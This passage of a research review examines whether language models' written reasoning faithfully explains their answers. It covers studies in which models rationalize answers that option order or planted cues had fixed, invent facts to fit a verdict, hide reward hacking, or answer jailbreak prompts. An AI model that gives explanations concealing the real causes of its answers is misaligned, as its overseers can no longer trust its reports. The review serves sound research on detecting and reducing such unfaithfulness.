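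These measures are not directly comparable, but the results fit the idea that reasoning helps most when it leads the model to notice a difference between the options, such as a mistake in one of two responses. A small model may find no such difference on exam questions that are too hard for it. A choice between two portfolios depends on an attitude to risk that the prompt doesn't specify, so the model can justify either one. Comparing two wrongs of similar severity may pose the same difficulty, but none of these three experiments included moral comparisons.

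## Does the written reasoning reveal that the order decided the verdict?

A reasoning model might condemn whichever comes first, lying or promise-breaking, and give a sensible argument each time. At least three explanations fit this pattern.

The order may have settled the answer before the model wrote anything, which would make the reasoning a post-hoc rationalization. It may instead have changed which considerations came up, such as trust, and those considerations then determined the verdict. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* calls this path dependence. The two acts may also be so close that there are honest reasons for either verdict.

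### Tests that could separate the explanations

Researchers can check whether the model already has an answer before it starts reasoning. They can force it to answer directly, or train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. They can also cut off a reasoning trace partway and have the model finish it several times, or move a trace into a prompt that lists the options in the other order. The table shows the result to expect if only one explanation were true.

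| Test | Order settled the answer | Order changed the considerations | Near-tie with honest reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe before the reasoning, in both orders | Strong leanings that differ with the order | Little difference between the orders | Weak leanings in both orders |
| Cut the trace and finish it several times | Same verdict from the start | Verdict becomes fixed once certain considerations appear | Verdict varies until late |
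| Move the trace to the other order | Verdict follows the new order | Verdict follows the trace | Verdict follows the trace, less reliably |
| Allow the answer "about equally wrong" | Model still picks one | Model still picks one | Model often declares a tie |

Real cases can be mixtures, because the order can most easily decide an answer or sway the reasoning when the options are nearly tied.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that a model given a finished chain of reasoning tends to copy the stated answer instead of working through the steps again. Researchers would therefore have to delete the conclusion from a reasoning trace before moving it. They would also have to replace any "option A" with the act it stood for.

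A simpler check is whether the trace mentions the order. A statement that the order affected the verdict would be informative, but a trace that doesn't mention the order is consistent with every column of the table.

### Examples whose answer is always A

The best-known evidence that a model's explanation can omit a cause of its answer comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman, 2023). Models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing a series of worked examples in which the right answer was always A. According to *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), the models wrote reasoning that justified A on the new question too, and did not mention the pattern. The result doesn't show whether the pattern fixed the answer first or shaped the reasoning along the way.

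Example questions whose answer is always B have little effect on some newer models. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave Claude 4.1 Opus, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro three such medical exam questions, followed by a new one. When the right answer to the new question was not B, the models picked B only 1–2% of the time. No explanation mentioned position, but the pattern hardly influenced the answers. Without the pattern, the models got 86–92% of the 100 questions right, so the test probably contained few near-ties between options.

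An explicit hint had far more effect. When the prompt named a wrong option as correct, the models chose it in 74–85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of those cases, and the other two models almost never did.

### Reversed questions about facts

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem without planting a cue. They asked models questions such as "Does Lota, Chile have larger area than Buffalo, New York?" and then swapped the two places, so that one correct answer was yes and the other no. A model that answers "yes" to both questions picks the first-named place as larger both times, so polarity bias and position bias produce the same answers in this test.

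The test had 4,834 pairs of questions about places, books, films, songs, historical figures and news articles, most of them obscure. Each model reasoned step by step and answered every question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues called a pair unfaithful if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. Answering "yes" ten times to one question and five times to the other is just enough.
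2. Over all questions of the same type, such as which of two books is longer, the share of "yes" answers was at least five points away from 50%.
3. The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that general lean.

The last two conditions exclude isolated mistakes. The table lists the fifteen models, several of which are versions or settings of the same system. Its last two columns show how often a second model found that the facts or the line of argument in the reasoning had changed between the two questions. A pair can show both changes.

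| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Of these, changed facts | Of these, changed argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 51% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 67% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 76% | 28% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 99% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 36% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | 88% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 14% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 68% | 22% |
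| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% | 92% | 8% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% | 92% | 23% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 100% | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking up to 64,000 tokens | 0.25% | 78% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking up to 1,024 tokens | 0.04% | 100% | 0% |

The base model Llama 3.1 70B had a rate of 3.25%, so the problem doesn't begin with preference tuning. With thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly failed in another way. In 94% of its unfaithful pairs, it kept the same reasoning but did not reverse the final yes or no.

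Thinking models had lower rates than their ordinary counterparts, but Claude's near-zero rate came partly from declining to answer. It gave no clear answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions with the small thinking budget and on 6.5% with the large one. On some of those questions, Claude made up reasons for a yes or a no when it reasoned for longer.

Ambiguous questions could account for many of the contradictions at the bottom of the table. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the filters and judged 2.0% ambiguous, a higher percentage than the unfaithfulness rates of nine of the fifteen models. When the team restricted the test to less ambiguous questions about location, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no unfaithful pairs, but 9.06% of GPT-4o-mini's pairs were still unfaithful, so ambiguity can't explain the higher rates as easily.

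### Rationalization or different memories?

The main objection is that a change of wording may make a model recall different facts, in which case the reasoning would accurately report what the model recalled. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they haven't established the direction of causation, but they give several reasons to doubt that recall explains everything.

Sometimes a model states the same facts in both orders but applies a different standard to them. Asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered "no" 198 times out of 200. Asked the reverse, where the correct answer is "yes", it answered "no" 126 times, often arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, the argument changed but the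 facts did not in a median of 18% of those pairs. Only the facts changed in a median of 52%, so differences in recall could explain about half of the pairs.

In thinking mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could date the Indian film *Taal* to 1999 but could not date *Puratchikkaaran*. Asked directly for the second film's date, it gave years from 1987 to 2013. Asked whether *Taal* was the later film, it answered "yes" 25 times out of 25. Asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* was later, it answered "yes" 23 times out of 25 and changed that film's date to fit the answer.

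If the model had guessed the dates independently of the question, they would be unlikely to fit its wording so closely. The model may have settled on "yes" and then supplied a date, or the words "released later than" may have led it to a date that produced "yes". It expressed uncertainty about the date in 32% of the thinking traces but in none of the final responses.

Arcuschin and colleagues also trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Using activations from before the reasoning began, the best probe explained about two thirds of the variation in how often the model said "yes" to different types of question. This is evidence that a bias exists before the model starts reasoning, but the probe predicted the rate of "yes" answers for each type of question, not individual answers.

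### How early is the answer there?

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) predicted individual answers with a probe on the model's activations at the last token before the reasoning. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes/no question. One kind asked whether a social interaction is acceptable, which is close to a moral judgment. They randomized which letter meant yes, so the probe had to track the answer's content rather than its letter.

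Given one social acceptability question that the model would go on to answer "yes" and one that it would answer "no", the probe ranked the two correctly more than 99% of the time in every model. On logical deduction, where reasoning generally improved accuracy most, the figure was 69–88%.

An early answer isn't necessarily biased. The models were about as accurate on the social questions without reasoning (79–90%) as with it (81–89%), so many of these questions were probably clear enough for a quick judgment to get right. Testing for order effects would also require comparing the early leaning on the same question in two orders, which Cox and colleagues didn't do.

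An early answer can still change. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, but replacing it with a misleading argument changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model.

Cox and colleagues then steered the models toward the wrong answer by adding the probe's direction to their activations as the models wrote. This often flipped the answer. The reasoning then sometimes included a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and sometimes had true premises that didn't support the conclusion. A reader can check for both of these signs of rationalization. In a test on one reasoning model, the probes had some success, but steering rarely changed the answer.

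*The Last Word Often Wins* found a different pattern on school math problems. It cut traces after each step and asked for the answer. The two small Qwen models it tested rarely gave the right answer after the early steps, and their accuracy rose with more steps, so the order can't have settled the answer before the model worked it out.

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, help to explain the contrast. They measured how strongly three small models favored an answer before reasoning, and most closely analyzed Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When a model strongly favored an answer, it usually kept that answer after reasoning, whether right or wrong, and its reasoning was shorter and gave fewer arguments against the alternatives. When the initial preference was weak, the final answer depended more on the particular reasoning the model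 produced, and the model was more likely to pick an answer that this reasoning did not support.

Flips are most common in near-ties. For these cases, the results of Wan and colleagues therefore point more toward the order steering the reasoning than toward an answer fixed in advance. But if researchers measure a model's leaning in only one order, a large effect of the order can look like a strong leaning.

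### What a first impression does to the reasoning

Dang et al. studied what happens when reasoning contradicts an early guess. They made three reasoning models answer immediately, 64 times per question, and compared these guesses with the answer after full reasoning. The tasks included counting letters in words, logic puzzles and competition mathematics.

Reasoning often corrected the guess. On letter counting with Chinese prompts, DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right 55.8% of the time, compared with 99.2% for its answer after reasoning. But the correction took extra text. On three of the question sets, traces were 21–43% longer for the half of the questions where the guesses were further from the eventual answer. Difficulty doesn't easily explain the added length, because the models took about as long to reach their first answer in both halves. The extra text came afterward, as they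 went back over that answer.

Two interventions on a 14-billion-parameter model support a causal link:

- **Removing the question.** Once a trace had reached its first answer, Dang et al. deleted the question from the prompt and let the model continue. The text after that point shrank by 31–53%. Accuracy fell slightly on letter counting and rose on the harder tasks, for example from 36.7% to 46.7% on the 2025 edition of a mathematics contest, a gain of three problems out of 30.
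- **Planting a guess.** They trained the model on statements of the answer to particular questions. False statements lengthened its later reasoning on those questions from 356 to 455 tokens and lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 83.4%, compared with training on statements about other questions. True statements shortened the reasoning from 601 to 412 tokens and raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%.

The order of two options might affect a model the way a planted guess does, but a model can check a guess about the number of letters by counting them. Dang et al. limit their conclusions to tasks with explicit answers and note that bias is harder to define for open-ended tasks.

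### Right in one order, for the right reason

Ebadian and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, look most closely at the reasoning that accompanies an order-dependent choice. They took 1,858 experiment designs from published machine learning papers and planted one flaw in a copy of each, such as a comparison that gives one method more tuning than the other. A typical design was about 1,050 words, and the edit changed 2% of it. Models saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the sounder design each time.

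Even strong models often chose correctly in only one of the two orders, usually the one with the original design first. Ebadian and colleagues checked whether these successes were lucky by giving another model the reasoning behind the correct choice and a description of the planted flaw, then asking whether the reasoning had identified the flawed element and why it was a flaw.

| Model | Pairs right in only one order | Of these, reasoning names the planted flaw |
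|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 92.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 86.4% |

The model usually explained correctly why the flaw matters, which counts against pure rationalization. If order alone had determined the choice and the model had then made up a justification, its reasons should often have been generic or wrong. This evidence is limited because the two designs hardly differ except in the edit, so a model that had already chosen the original would soon find the flaw when producing a justification.

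The order still matters despite this result. On nearly half of the pairs, Opus 4.6 could explain the flaw when the original came first, yet it chose the flawed design when the order changed. In one example, a model wrote that excluding certain failures from the results "raises a red flag". With the designs swapped, it praised the same exclusion for isolating the effect under study. Random variation probably accounts for some of the switches, since most models answered only once per order, but it wouldn't favor the original when it comes first.

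Even on pairs where the verdict was right in both orders, several models reported less confidence and wrote longer traces when the original came second. The effect was strongest in the Opus models, clear in GPT-5.5 and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In five models, the traces were longer even on pairs where the reported confidence stayed the same. Ebadian and colleagues suspect that reading the flawed design first influences the judgment of the original. The longer traces would also fit a model reasoning past a bad first impression, as in the experiments of Dang et al.

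Other results suggest that the reasoning does influence the verdicts here. More reasoning effort raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders for every model tested, with diminishing returns. Telling Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one design contained a flaw also helped on a set of hard pairs. The models could apparently recognize many of the flaws but gave them too little weight.

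Some of the switches may have occurred in pairs that were nearly tied in quality. Human reviewers accepted the planted flaw as real in an estimated 86% of the pairs. They accepted it in only 66% of the reviewed pairs that the three strongest models had all failed, and often rejected it because the edit looked like a legitimate alternative.

### Training the reasoning to stay the same

Chua and colleagues tried to remove such influences by training. Their method, bias-augmented consistency training, has three steps:

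1. The model reasons through a question with no misleading cue in the prompt.
2. The researchers add a cue that favors a randomly chosen option, such as a user's remark that B seems right.
3. They train the model to write its original reasoning in response to the prompt with the cue.

The method needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for moral questions. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on prompts that suggested an answer, then measured how much more often it chose a wrong option when a cue pointed to it than when there was no cue. For suggested answers, the difference fell from 23 to 3 percentage points, a cut of 86%. For eight kinds of bias that the training had not covered, the average rate fell from 43% to 27%, a cut of 37%. It fell only to 38% in a control model trained on its own reasoning without cues.

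Position bias was the exception. When GPT-3.5 judged which of two responses was better, swapping them changed 51% of its verdicts before the training and 49% after it. The control did slightly better, at 48%. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to ignore misleading text, which an order effect doesn't involve.

Researchers can get unbiased reasoning to train on by leaving the user's remark out of the prompt, but they can't leave out the order, because every prompt with two options puts one of them first. To train against order bias, they would have to choose which order's reasoning to treat as the standard, or reward agreement between the orders, as the permutation-aware training described earlier does.

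*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) later applied the method to flattery of the user and to prompts designed to defeat safety training. It also tested a version that trains the model's internal activations to be consistent instead of its text. Training on text protected better against the harmful prompts, while training on activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless ones.

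*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports in its title that consistency training makes models follow cues less without teaching them to be selective about which ones they follow. That would be a minor drawback for option order, because the order of two acts is never a reason to condemn one of them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) raises a more serious worry for moral questions, because a model can be consistently wrong.

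Another approach is to train the model to disclose the influence. Arcuschin and colleagues cite 2025 work by Turpin and others on models that exploit flaws in their training rewards. Training the models to write in their reasoning that they are doing this cut the share of undetected cases from 88% to 6%. A similar method might teach a model to write that two acts are close and that it may be favoring the one listed first.

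### From factual questions to moral verdicts

Researchers can see without an answer key that a moral verdict changed with the order, but they need one to say which verdict was wrong. The studies of facts and experiment designs rely on being able to identify the wrong answer. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that unfaithful reasoning is harder to detect on subjective questions, because several valid arguments may exist.

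Some of the warning signs carry over to moral comparisons. When a model compares lying to a friend with breaking a promise, the prompt supplies the facts, so a reader can notice if the model invents a ruined friendship to make the lie seem worse. A model might also weigh consequences when the options come in one order and duties when they come in the other, much as Gemini changed its account of "south of". This change of standard is harder to judge, because people reasonably care about both and there is no reference, like a map, to settle which should count for more.

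The reassuring result in *Tampered ML* applies less well to close moral comparisons. Its designs contained a planted flaw, so a model that named the flaw had found a real problem. In a close moral comparison, there are real objections to both acts, so a model can name one whether it reached its verdict by reasoning or started with the verdict.

The results on early answers suggest that rationalization is a greater risk for moral verdicts than for arithmetic, since the judgments of social acceptability were readable before the reasoning began. Those results come from five small models and questions on which most people would probably agree. Neither they nor the free-text verdicts in Huang's study show how early a large reasoning model decides a close case, or whether the order determines its verdict.

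None of the tests in the first table requires an answer key, so researchers could run them unchanged on moral comparisons. For closed models, they could still allow ties and compare repeated answers in both orders. A user who has only one trace can't run any of the tests, but can swap the two acts and ask again in a new conversation.
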